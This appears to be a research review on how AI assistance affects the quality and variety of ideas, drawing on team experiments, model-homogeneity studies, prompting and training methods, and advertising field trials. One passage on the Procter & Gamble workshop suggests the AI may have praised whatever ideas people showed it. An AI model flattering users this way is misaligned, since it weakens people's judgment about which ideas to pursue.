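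Late access looks better if the client values a long list of proposals. The early-access advantage was 0.36 points for the average proposal and 0.22 for the best one (p = 0.055). The late-access teams had a higher total because they submitted more proposals. Adding 0.1 points for each proposal was enough to put late access clearly ahead of no AI.

#### Why AI judges missed the cost

Huang and colleagues also had ten language models score the proposals, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1. The models gave teams with AI higher scores than teams without it, but scored teams with early and late access almost equally. The difference between early and late access was −0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.59 for the human specialists on the same scale.

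One reason is that the AI judges marked long submissions down less. For each additional proposal in a submission, the human raters gave 0.18 points less and the AI judges 0.06 less. Adjusting for the number of proposals narrows the gap between the two panels by about a sixth. Also adjusting for prose quality and the share of AI-written sentences narrows it by about 30% in total.

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from how the two panels judged the same proposals. The specialists rated the late-access ideas less original and less suitable, but the AI judges did not. Favouritism towards a related model doesn't seem to be the cause, because removing the DeepSeek judges changed almost nothing.

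The human raters could be wrong instead, since they agreed with one another only modestly. But their ratings are closer to how a client or product manager would judge the ideas. A firm that relies on AI to score ideas could check a sample of the scores against its own experts' ratings, particularly when comparing ways of working that produce different numbers of ideas.

### Whether early AI helps or narrows

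Huang and colleagues measured how good a team's proposals were, whereas most of the evidence against using AI early in a project concerns how much different people's work overlaps. Early use can improve a team's proposals and also make them more like other teams' proposals. For example, twenty ideas from an AI system give a team a better set to choose from, even if a rival team receives many of the same ideas.

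The team experiment offers only indirect evidence on that overlap. Whether teams got access early or late, relative to the screen, made no detectable difference to how similar their submissions were to other teams' submissions. Huang and colleagues do not report whether submissions in both groups were more alike than those from teams without AI. One warning sign is that, with early access, the number of the team's own ideas in its written pool fell from 3.9 to 1.3. If every team in a firm worked this way, the firm would depend much more on what the AI suggested.

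Working in a team may have made AI more useful at the early stage. Three people discussed the ideas and discarded about two-thirds of them, whereas someone writing a single story can take the first suggestion and stop. But Huang and colleagues did not test people working alone, so the benefit could come from the selection stage rather than from having colleagues. A freelancer who asks for twenty ideas and sets aside time to choose might gain as much.

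Huang and colleagues also use the screening step to reconcile two earlier findings. Qin and colleagues found that writers converged on AI suggestions if they saw them before thinking of their own ideas, but not if they saw them afterwards. Hou and colleagues found that AI improved design work at the idea stage, but at the implementation stage it helped novices and slowed experts. Huang and colleagues argue that Qin's writers saw the suggestions before any screening in both cases, so that result concerns anchoring. In Hou's experiment, the help that slowed experts came after the screening.

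This suggests that teams that want both quality and variety could write down their own ideas first, use AI to add more, and then compare them all before committing to any. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East similarly suggests that firms could require staff to submit their own options before consulting AI. This order would stop AI from replacing the team's own ideas at the outset and would still give the team many ideas to screen.

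This sequence may not fully protect variety. A few minutes of planning didn't in Jo and Raghavan's story trial, although those writers had no separate stage for comparing ideas. Huang and colleagues didn't test the sequence, because their early-access teams could use AI from the first minute.

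## Tests of prompting and training AI for more varied output

Hosanagar and Ahn suggest training and prompting AI systems for more variety as an alternative to human involvement, but they didn't test it. Other researchers have, mostly with models working alone. Several methods make AI output more varied, and a few have come close to human variety on particular tasks. Simply rewording a prompt adds less variety than the usual diversity scores suggest.

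### How alike AI answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. For the 25 models they examined most closely, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs. When the researchers asked for a description of a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "sleek, without compromising". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page. A firm that uses a different AI system from its rivals may therefore still get much the same ideas.

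Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, agree that models repeat themselves but argue that these scores exaggerate how much. Jiang and colleagues compared the scores only with those for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which are between 0.1 and 0.2. But two metaphors about time share a topic and a format even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differed. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, so a score that high doesn't mean that two answers share an idea. The models do still repeat ideas, since 61.2% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8 in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests.

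Neither team compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that most submissions came from AI. People might overuse the river metaphor too, which goes back at least to Heraclitus.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 50 from each, and had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of all answers and in 85.1% of those that gave only one metaphor.

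The researchers summarized such results as an effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones. If one idea accounts for 80% of a set and four others for 5% each, the effective number is about 2.2 rather than five. The single-metaphor answers about time had an effective number of 1.86.

### Whether newer models are more varied

Newer models have so far shown little sign of giving more varied output. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across 12 topics, answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with what Jiang and colleagues had found for older models. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 produced fewer than two distinct hypotheses in 20 answers.

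These tests used short tasks and plain prompts, and they did not include the strongest models of December 2026. Still, they suggest that managers shouldn't expect the next upgrade to fix the lack of variety in AI output.

### How post-training narrows a model's output

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. The result, called a base model, gives some probability to many different answers. Developers then give it further training, known as post-training, to make its answers more useful. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, explain how this can reduce variety:

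1. People compare answers to the same request and choose the ones they prefer.
2. Developers train the model to produce answers that people would prefer, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model.
3. If people tend to prefer familiar text, even when a less familiar answer is just as good, typical answers earn a bonus.
4. The model then gives its most typical answers even more often.

In their formula, an answer's score is its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability in the base model. The weight α measures how strongly people favour typical text, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the base model. The best policy under this scoring is:

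new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results have to be rescaled to add up to 1. If people have any preference for typical text, γ is greater than 1.

Suppose two jokes are equally good, and the base model tells the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. If α is twice β, γ is 3, so the probabilities are cubed to give 0.216 and 0.064, which rescale to 0.77 and 0.23. If two colleagues each ask for a joke, the chance that they get the same one rises from 52% to 65%. With γ at 10, the first joke would come up 98% of the time.

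To test whether people favour typical text, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. However, the more typical of two equally correct answers may also be clearer, which would be a sound reason to prefer it.

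Typicality bias is probably only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues used a poetry task to compare versions of Tulu 3 that its developers had released from each stage of training. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. It fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and to 10.8% after training on preferences. More than half of the loss occurred before the model had seen any preference data.

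Other evidence points to several causes:

- *Narrative Flattening* (2026) also compares versions of one model and finds that each stage of post-training narrowed its fiction further.
- *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu that found the opposite for supervised fine-tuning, which preserved variety until preference training reduced it.
- The same paper describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.
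- Yun, An and colleagues, in *The Price of Format*, found that the hidden markers chatbots use to separate a user's message from the reply also restrict what a model writes.

A manager can't remove any of these causes from a commercial model. But post-training seems to make atypical answers rarer without eliminating them, which is why a different prompt can sometimes produce them.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

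To get more varied output, Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a prompt that asks the model for five responses and the probability of each. They argue that a model asked for one joke returns the most typical one, but that asking for a set of jokes with probabilities produces something closer to the base model's full range. The user can also ask only for responses with a probability below a limit such as 0.10, and lowering that limit increased variety.

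In one example, the researchers asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye". All three stories they show from an ordinary prompt began with a woman called Elara vanishing from the home she shared with a man called Liam. The three from verbalized sampling were about an email from a friend, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

Across models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, the method raised diversity scores for creative writing to between 1.6 and 2.1 times those of an ordinary prompt. People noticed the difference too. They rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

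| Task | One answer per request | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. For poems and stories, asking for probabilities added about 0.3 points.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) casts more doubt on whether asking for probabilities helps. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the range within 100 answers when the prompt asked for all of them, but 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. A small Llama model covered 92.4% and 89.3%, respectively. An agency that wants a list of names or slogans could therefore start by just asking for many. There is better evidence that asking for probabilities helps with longer pieces.

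The effect on quality is less clear. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the judge, scored the poems about as highly as those from other methods. But when Zhang and colleagues separated large models from small ones, both plain lists and the standard form of verbalized sampling lowered quality somewhat, though less in large models. Adding step-by-step reasoning or spreading the request over several turns removed the loss in large models. People did not rate quality, and the 25.7% improvement in "human evaluation scores" that the researchers report measures how varied the poems were.

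Asking for too many responses at once also lowers quality, so the researchers used batches of five for creative writing. The choice among the five is best left to a person or a random draw rather than the model. In one case in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the mix it was supposed to produce.

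### Asking for ideas that differ

Before verbalized sampling, researchers tried simpler instructions. Boussioux and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for business ideas one after another and told it to make each one different from those before it. Evaluators rated these ideas higher than ideas from separate requests.

The instruction may add less variety to stories. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to make each story very different from its earlier ones, but its stories remained in the same low-diversity group as those of other commercial models. The instruction also works only within one conversation, so ten copywriters who each open a new chat may still start with the same idea.

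*Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) compared several ways of prompting GPT-4 for product ideas. With no special prompt, GPT-4's ideas were less varied than those of groups of people. According to Wan and Kalman, the most effective prompt made the model work step by step.

Terwiesch and colleagues later tested a prompt of this kind, in which the model drafts short ideas, makes them more different from one another and then writes them up. It clearly helped GPT-4 but made only a modest difference to GPT-4o, so a prompt that works on one model may be less useful on the next. The second-best strategy they tested was to have a person choose the customer problem and the AI propose a solution. Unaided people still had the most varied ideas.

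Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether rewording a request helps. One version told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Another told it to think of the metaphor most language models would choose and then do something else. These and three other versions raised most measures based on embeddings, in some cases dramatically.

The number of ideas changed much less. Across 12 topics, the effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0 with the two prompts above, a difference that could be due to chance. Among answers that the AI labeller could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the share of answers it couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those answers might be unusually inventive or merely obscure, and the researchers didn't measure quality. A manager who relied on an embedding score alone could think the AI had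 produced new ideas when only the imagery had changed.

### Giving the AI different personas

Wan and Kalman thought AI had made stories more alike in Doshi and Hauser's experiment because everyone received ideas from the same prompt. They had an OpenAI model invent ten characters by combining traits such as cultural background, profession and style of thinking. GPT-4o then wrote 30 story ideas in the manner of each character.

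| Source of the story ideas | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| One generic prompt, run 30 times | 0.910 |
| One persona | 0.874 |
| Different personas | 0.829 |

The comparison with the generic prompt overstates the benefit of the personas. The generic ideas came from GPT-4 in 30 separate runs, while each persona's ideas came from GPT-4o in a single list, and asking for a list can itself increase variety. The fall from 0.874 to 0.829 is better evidence, because the personas' ideas all came from the same model and the same kind of request.

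Some personas were much more useful than others. The most distinctive was Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, whose stories featured a floating hotel and aliens who communicated through balloon animals. The least distinctive was Elena, a North American entrepreneur. Wan and Kalman suggest that Elena's background resembled what is common in the model's training data.

The researchers then had 97 people write short stories. About a third worked unaided, and the others could request either one or up to five of the persona ideas. The stories of people with access to AI were no more alike than the unaided ones. By one analysis, the stories of people who could request only one idea were more varied than the unaided ones (p = 0.019), but a more cautious analysis of the same stories found no significant difference (p = 0.10). The study was about a third the size of Doshi and Hauser's and had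 only a 55% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one it observed. It suggests that varied AI ideas can prevent the loss of variety, but doesn't establish that they increase it. Wan and Kalman didn't measure the quality of the stories.

### Changing the sampling settings

Temperature is the setting people most often suggest for making AI less predictable. A higher temperature makes unlikely words more likely. In the two-joke example, a temperature of 3 would in principle return the probabilities from 0.77 and 0.23 to 0.6 and 0.4. In practice, models choose one word at a time, and a high temperature also makes wrong and incoherent words more likely.

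Jiang and colleagues combined a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which discards words that are much less likely than the most likely word. Even so, 81% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.7. Yun and colleagues also found that answers stayed similar at high temperatures.

Schaeffer and colleagues object that this is weak evidence about other remedies, because ratings collected by min-p's own developers show no gain in variety over ordinary sampling. The objection is fair, but it gives managers no reason to rely on min-p. Adjusting temperature can still be a useful addition. Zhang and colleagues found that combining it with verbalized sampling gave a better balance of variety and quality than using it with an ordinary prompt, though many office chat tools don't offer the setting.

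### Training a model to value difference

Developers can also change how a model is trained. In ordinary preference training, a model is given pairs of texts written for the same prompt and learns to favour the better one. Chung and colleagues weighted each pair by how much the better text differed from the other texts for that prompt, so the model learned more from good stories that were also unusual. The most typical text had a weight of 0, and the average weight was 1.

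They used stories from a Reddit forum where many people respond to the same writing prompt, and treated upvotes as a sign of quality. Their best model, based on the small Llama 3.1 8B, was about as varied in content as the human stories and only slightly less varied in style. A separate model trained to predict upvotes scored the best model's stories about as highly as GPT-4o's. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports a 23% gain in variety and a 5% loss in quality scores.

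Five of the paper's authors also compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. They judged the new model's set more varied than GPT-4o's every time, and thought it contained the best story in 68% of comparisons, against 24% for GPT-4o. But they read only summaries, so they couldn't assess the prose.

Some of the advantage over GPT-4o came from the training data, since models with ordinary training on the same Reddit stories already produced more varied output than the commercial models. Against a model with ordinary preference training, the new model's set of outputs was more varied in 62% of comparisons and less varied in 26%, with no significant difference in quality.

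The method needs several good texts for each prompt. With at most four per prompt, quality fell, probably because too many examples had a weight of 0. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 fixed this but made the output somewhat less varied.

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use a similar method in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, rewarding a model for both quality and variety of meaning. However, *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that stories from models with diversity-preserving training still had similar emotional arcs and types of opening. Scores based on words or embeddings can miss these similarities, though a reader who sees twenty stories in a row might notice them.

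### Why the gap grows with the number of texts

Moon, Green and Kushlev (2025), in *Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Creative Diversity*, tested whether better prompts and settings could make GPT-4 as varied as people. They used 2,200 college admissions essays and measured the diversity growth rate, which is how much new material each additional essay adds to the set. According to the summary in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), each extra human essay added more new ideas than each extra GPT-4 essay. The gap widened as the number of essays grew, and changes to prompts and settings did not close it.

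To see why the gap would widen, suppose an AI system picks at random from 10 equally likely ideas and a group of people picks from 50. The table gives the expected number of different ideas.

| Texts collected | AI, 10 possible ideas | People, 50 possible ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 31.8 |

With five texts from each, the AI's texts look almost as varied as people's. By the fiftieth, the AI's texts add almost no new ideas, while people's still do. A small trial can therefore make an AI system's output look much more varied than it will be when a whole department uses the system.

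Admissions essays may be an unusually hard test because applicants can write about their own lives, which GPT-4 can't do. But a firm can give its AI system details about real customers and products. GPT-4 is also an old model. On two of Nguyen and colleagues' hypothesis tasks, a mixture of newer models with personas produced almost as many distinct ideas as people did, although in sets of only 20.

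Hosanagar and Ahn's alternative is therefore possible, but adding "be original" to a prompt isn't enough. The methods that came closest to human variety either used many models and personas or retrained a model on varied human writing.

### What a manager can do without training a model

The most promising change is to give the AI different material to work from. For a campaign, a manager could give each copywriter a different customer problem, audience or setting to put in the prompt. This resembles Terwiesch and colleagues' strategy of having people choose the problem. Assigning the starting points is better than letting staff choose them, since several people might choose the same one. If the team uses personas, it should favour unusual ones and check that they lead to different ideas.

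Staff can then ask for about five options at a time instead of one, with or without a probability for each, and compare options across the team before developing any. Using several AI systems is most likely to help when AI also writes the final text. Raising the temperature and asking for more creative answers are easy to try but unreliable ways to get more variety.

A team can test a new prompt on its own work:

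1. Choose several past briefs for which staff came up with ideas before they used AI. Those ideas show how varied the team was without it.
2. Collect perhaps 50 ideas per brief with the usual prompt and 50 with the new one. If staff normally work in separate chats, use separate chats for the test.
3. Put all the ideas into the same format and length, and hide where they came from.
4. Ask someone to group ideas that are essentially the same. Count the groups after 5, 20 and 50 ideas, and note how large the biggest group is.
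5. Have people who resemble the client or customer rate the ideas, including whether each one is usable.

If each old brief produced only 20 human ideas, the fair comparison is with 20 AI ideas per brief. Embedding scores can help find likely duplicates, but the count of distinct ideas should decide the result. A language model could do the first round of grouping, as long as a person checks a sample and any ideas the model couldn't place.

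Testing on one brief isn't enough, because topics differ a lot. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 12 topics and found that the effective number of ideas rose by about a fifth, but they still couldn't rule out chance. A manager should look for a clear improvement on most of the briefs, without more unusable ideas or a drop in the quality of the best few.

The team should also repeat the test whenever its AI system changes, which may be soon. Providers retired two of Schaeffer and colleagues' 15 models before the researchers finished their checks.

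## Field experiments in companies and live advertising

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online workers with little to lose from a weak idea. Other researchers have studied professionals working on their own company's problems or shown ads to real customers. The live advertising tests provide some of the best evidence for giving people a smaller role in the work.

### New products at Procter & Gamble

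*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. Between May and July 2024, each spent a day in an online workshop on a real problem from their own business unit, such as baby care or grooming. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, as the company's early product teams do. The AI tool ran on GPT-4 or, in July, GPT-4o. The best proposals would go to business unit leaders, so participants had a reason to try hard.

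Experts rated each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or how. The table gives average quality relative to people working alone without AI, in standard deviations.

| Who did the work | Proposals | Quality | Share rated in the top tenth | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 5.8% | 381 |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% | 412 |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% | 886 |
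| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% | 925 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. The researchers think AI supplied some of what a colleague from another department would have contributed. Among people working alone without AI, research staff leaned towards technical solutions and commercial staff towards market-oriented ones, but this difference disappeared among those who used AI.

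Pairs gained less from AI than people working alone. It raised their average by 0.15, which could be chance (p = 0.24). Procter & Gamble cared most about its best ideas, and pairs with AI had the most proposals in the top tenth, but their lead over pairs without AI could also be chance (p = 0.19). A firm that already puts people from different departments together can't assume that AI will improve their proposals as much as it improves one person's.

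Polish is unlikely to explain the whole gain from AI. AI more than doubled the length of the proposals, but the researchers found no link between length and quality among people without AI, and correcting for typing errors barely changed the results. The short ideas people wrote at the start of the workshop were also better with AI. Raters may still have liked the AI's fluent prose, and many participants took more than three-quarters of their final sentences from the AI.

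People whose regular job included product development gained at least as much from AI (0.43) as those who did it less often (0.32), so AI also helped people who had experience of the task.

No group had AI write the proposals alone, so the experiment can't show whether the professionals improved on what GPT-4 would have produced by itself. This matters because, in pooled experiments, people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Procter & Gamble also gave money to the Harvard institute involved, and one of the researchers, Karim Lakhani, had earlier consulted for the company.

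### Better ideas but weaker choices

Participants in the workshop each wrote five ideas, chose one and developed it into a full proposal. Because the number of ideas was fixed, AI could not help by producing more. This let the researchers see which step AI improved.

AI raised the average quality of the five ideas. The gap between each group's best and worst idea stayed about the same, so AI seems to have improved the whole set without removing the exceptional ideas.

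AI did not help people choose the best of their five ideas. Pairs without AI chose their highest-rated idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. Choosing at random would have succeeded 20% of the time. If the quality of the five ideas follows a bell curve, and a group that misses the best idea picks one of the other four at random, raising the success rate from 37% to 50% would improve the chosen idea by about 0.19 standard deviations. The ideas AI users chose were still better, because their ideas were better to begin with.

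The researchers conclude that human judgment is still valuable for selecting ideas, because people without AI chose better among their own ideas than people with AI did. But the experiment doesn't show that people choose better than AI does, since no group left the choice to AI and some participants may not have consulted it at that step. Pairs also had a colleague to argue with, which may explain part of their success.

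The researchers suggest two reasons why AI users chose less well. The AI may have praised whatever people showed it, or people may have known less about ideas they hadn't worked out themselves. AI users were also 9.2 percentage points less likely than people working alone without AI to expect their proposal to reach the top tenth. A team could close the AI tool and discuss the ideas with colleagues before choosing. Nobody at Procter & Gamble tested this, but it fits Huang and colleagues' finding that AI helped teams most when it supplied ideas before screening.

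In an endnote, the researchers mention that AI-assisted proposals were nevertheless more similar to one another in meaning than unaided ones. They leave open whether this matters for the company.

The researchers gave AI users a set of recommended prompts, but only 38% used them, and the rest did just as well. The prompts were for general product work, so the result doesn't show whether prompts designed for variety would have helped.

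### The earlier trial at Boston Consulting Group

A 2023 experiment at the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group had already made many managers worry about variety. In the trial, described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 758 knowledge workers did realistic consulting tasks, some with GPT-4. The study appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026, long after its results had spread (Harvard Business School, 2026).

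People often quote the trial's finding that the variety of ideas fell by 41%. That figure applies to one early model, so it is of historical interest. It also can't be compared directly with de Rooij and Biskjaer's pooled estimate, which is on a different scale.

The trial's more lasting contribution is the idea of a "jagged technology frontier". Within the same kind of work, AI improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about as hard. Managers therefore can't judge from a task's difficulty whether AI will do it well.

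### Making ads with an AI agent

In Ju and Aral's think-tank experiment, AI helped with some parts of an ad more than others. Teams with AI produced better text, while teams of two people produced better images. The 2,234 participants made 11,024 ads, and those tested live on X appeared about 5 million times.

The GPT-4o agent had access to the current ad, the brief and the conversation, and it could rewrite the text, choose an image or generate a new one with DALL-E 3. The person worked on the same ad at the same time, and only the person could submit it. Each session lasted 40 minutes.

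People with an AI partner made 50% more ads per worker than people paired with another person. According to the counts in Ju and Aral's two papers, the 1,258 people with AI made 7,266 ads, or about 5.8 each, while the other 976 people made about 3.9 each, or about 7.7 per pair. Replacing one of two colleagues with the agent would therefore give a manager three-quarters of the ads for half the staff time. The experiment can't show how much the agent adds for someone who would otherwise work alone.

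The ads made with AI were also more alike, but this depended on how people worked with the agent. People who kept their messages to the task made more and better ads with no loss of variety, while those who delegated more got better text but more similar ads. Social conversation helped pairs of people produce more, but in human–AI teams it was associated with fewer and worse ads.

People chose how to talk and how much to delegate, so these patterns may partly reflect who was better at making ads. The delegation result does match Jo and Raghavan's finding that the more varied camera pitches kept less of the AI's wording.

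#### Matching people with AI personalities

In their companion paper, Ju and Aral used the same human–AI teams to test whether the agent's personality mattered. They measured five personality traits in each person and randomly assigned each agent to show high or low levels of the same traits.

Three combinations clearly lowered the overall quality of the ads:

- extraverted people with a conscientious AI, which produced the worst ads
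- conscientious people with an agreeable AI
- neurotic people with a conscientious AI.

Ju and Aral think these agents carried out people's plans without questioning them. The AI disagreed in under 1% of messages, but the conversations offer little evidence that a lack of questioning was the cause. With extraverted people, for instance, the conscientious agents scored almost the same for questioning as the less conscientious ones (0.331 versus 0.335).

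This evidence does not yet justify sorting staff by personality. The researchers did not test the simpler step of telling every agent to criticize weak ideas. But the experiment shows that a prompt about an agent's manner can change the quality of the work, even when the prompt doesn't mention advertising.

### The case for leaving more to AI

People were active partners in the experiments above, but some live advertising results suggest they could do much less. An advertiser wants customers to respond, and customers' behaviour is better evidence of whether an ad works than a creative director's opinion. AI can cheaply produce many versions for the advertiser to test on the public. On this view, human ideas about what a good ad looks like mostly limit which ads get tried.

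*Digital Advertising's "Bitter Lesson" Moment*, an article in the investor newsletter MBI Deep Dives, compares this with Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that AI methods that rely on more computing and data tend to beat those that rely on human expertise. The article also quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who expects advertisers to supply an objective and a bank account and let AI work out nearly everything else.

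#### Images that learn from clicks

*Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, by Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura, comes closest to putting this into practice. They built an AI system to create background images for an outdoor-activities company's ads on Instagram. Daviet and Nishimura (2026), in their *Online Appendix*, describe its main parts:

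1. An image generator produces landscapes from a layout, such as where the sky and trees go, and a visual style.
2. Managers label images as acceptable for the brand or not, and one neural network learns to predict their answers.
3. Instagram users see a batch of images, and a second network learns to predict click rates.
4. The system picks the next batch for how much it would teach the networks about where the best images lie. This is called active learning.

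After nine rounds of testing, shown in the appendix, the chosen AI images drew clicks from 0.98% of showings, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's images, according to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher. That is about 33 more clicks per 10,000 showings, an increase of about half. The AI images were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.26 percentage points against 0.31, so an advertiser has less risk of running an image that performs poorly.

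A second AI system, which chose images only for their looks, reached 0.78%. It beat the designer by 0.13 percentage points, while the system that learned from clicks beat the designer by 0.33. The two systems differed in other ways too, but the gap suggests that customer data accounted for much of the click-trained system's advantage. INFORMS does not mention the designer receiving such feedback, and the designer might also have improved after seeing nine rounds of results.

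Eighteen months later, without further training, the AI images drew 3.38% and the company's current human-designed campaign drew 3.24%. INFORMS presents this as proof that what the system learned had lasted, but the AI images' lead had shrunk from about 50% to 4%. The season and the human ads had both changed, so the test can't show why the lead shrank.

#### Creating an ad or changing one

Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose tested whether it helps to start from a human design. Their abstract, in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), describes three kinds of ad: expert designs, expert designs modified by AI, and ads that AI created from scratch. The AI tools included Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E.

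The researchers ran ads for cosmetics brands on Google's display network for four months. The click rate was 3.73% for the experts' ads and 4.44% for those AI had created, a gain of 19%, according to *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, an article by Dataïads, which sells AI advertising tools. Ads that AI had modified did no better than the originals.

The true gain could be much smaller or larger than 19%. The campaign produced 4,026 clicks from 105,999 showings, spread over ten versions. If each version appeared equally often, a comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of roughly half a percentage point, and the measured gain was 0.71 points.

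The modified ads probably failed because AI had to work around a fixed layout. AI changed parts of these ads, such as backgrounds or faces, and viewers found the result less realistic, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. Ads made from scratch were easier to take in at a glance and aroused more emotion.

Lee and colleagues' results challenge the idea that people should do the early work and leave AI to finish it. But a finished layout constrains AI much more tightly than a concept does. Someone can decide that a shampoo ad should take place in a rainforest and still let AI compose the picture. The results are a reason not to ask AI to patch a finished design, but they don't show that people should stop choosing the idea.

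Clicks rose by about another 15% when AI also redesigned the packaging in the picture. Advertisers can use that result only if they are willing to change the real package, since otherwise the ad would show a product they don't sell.

#### Results from ordinary advertisers

The largest study, *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025), found no advantage for AI on average. It used data from Taboola, a company that places ads on news sites. In July 2023, Taboola gave advertisers a free tool that made images with Stable Diffusion 2, an old model by December 2026. Across the ads the researchers compared, viewers clicked on AI images 0.76% of the times they were shown and on human-made images 0.65% of the times.

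That lead disappeared when the researchers compared ads that the same advertiser had launched on the same day, in the same campaign and for the same product. Within the 1,186 sets that included both kinds of image, AI images did slightly worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With all the researchers' controls, the estimate is consistent with anything from about 13% fewer clicks for AI images to 6% more.

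The raw figures show how a platform's averages can mislead a manager. If advertisers mostly use AI in campaigns that would have done well anyway, AI will look better than it is. AdNews' *Study* (2026) reports that Taboola commissioned the research, which makes the finding of no difference more believable.

Exner and colleagues point out that AI images cost far less to make. If they bring in as many clicks as human-made images, a firm that needs only clicks has good reason to use them.

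### What people still did

None of these advertising systems ran without people. The table shows how much human work lay behind each result.

| Test | Clicks on AI images | Clicks on human images | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daviet and Nishimura, first test | 0.98% | 0.65% | Set the brief, labelled images as acceptable or not, and checked them against brand standards |
| Daviet and Nishimura, 18 months later | 3.38% | 3.24% | The same, with no new training |
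| Lee and colleagues | 4.44% | 3.73% | Chose the products and wrote the prompts |
| Exner and colleagues, raw averages | 0.76% | 0.65% | Wrote the prompts and picked from several images |

The managers in Daviet and Nishimura's test had a similar role to the students in Hosanagar and Ahn's AI-led design, but the managers' answers also taught the system what the company would accept. When a student rejected an idea, ChatGPT 3.5 offered another without learning a general rule from the rejection. Having people approve or reject ideas may therefore be more useful when the system learns from each answer.

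The managers' judgments also changed which images the system could choose. The images with the highest predicted click rates overlapped only a little with those the managers were most likely to approve. A system that chose images only by predicted click rate would often have picked ones the company didn't want. This is a good reason for people to keep setting the limits, even if they no longer make the images.

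The human work used for comparison was also limited. Daviet and Nishimura's first test used one professional designer, and another might have done better or worse. According to MBI Deep Dives, Lee and colleagues used a beauty retailer's past ads as their human baseline. Those ads may have been at a disadvantage against images made for the test, particularly if some viewers had already seen the ads.

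### When viewers know or suspect that AI made an ad

Lee and colleagues also ran ads labelled as created or edited by AI, which had a click rate of about 2.56%. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* attributes a 31.5% fall in click rate to disclosing the use of AI, but it compares these ads with unlabelled ads by human experts, which had a rate of 3.73%. Compared with the 4.44% for unlabelled ads created by AI, the fall is about 42%. This only roughly indicates the label's effect, because the 2.56% may also include ads that AI edited.

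The laboratory part of the study gives clearer evidence that the label itself affects ratings. People rated ads lower when they knew AI had made them, even when the images were identical.

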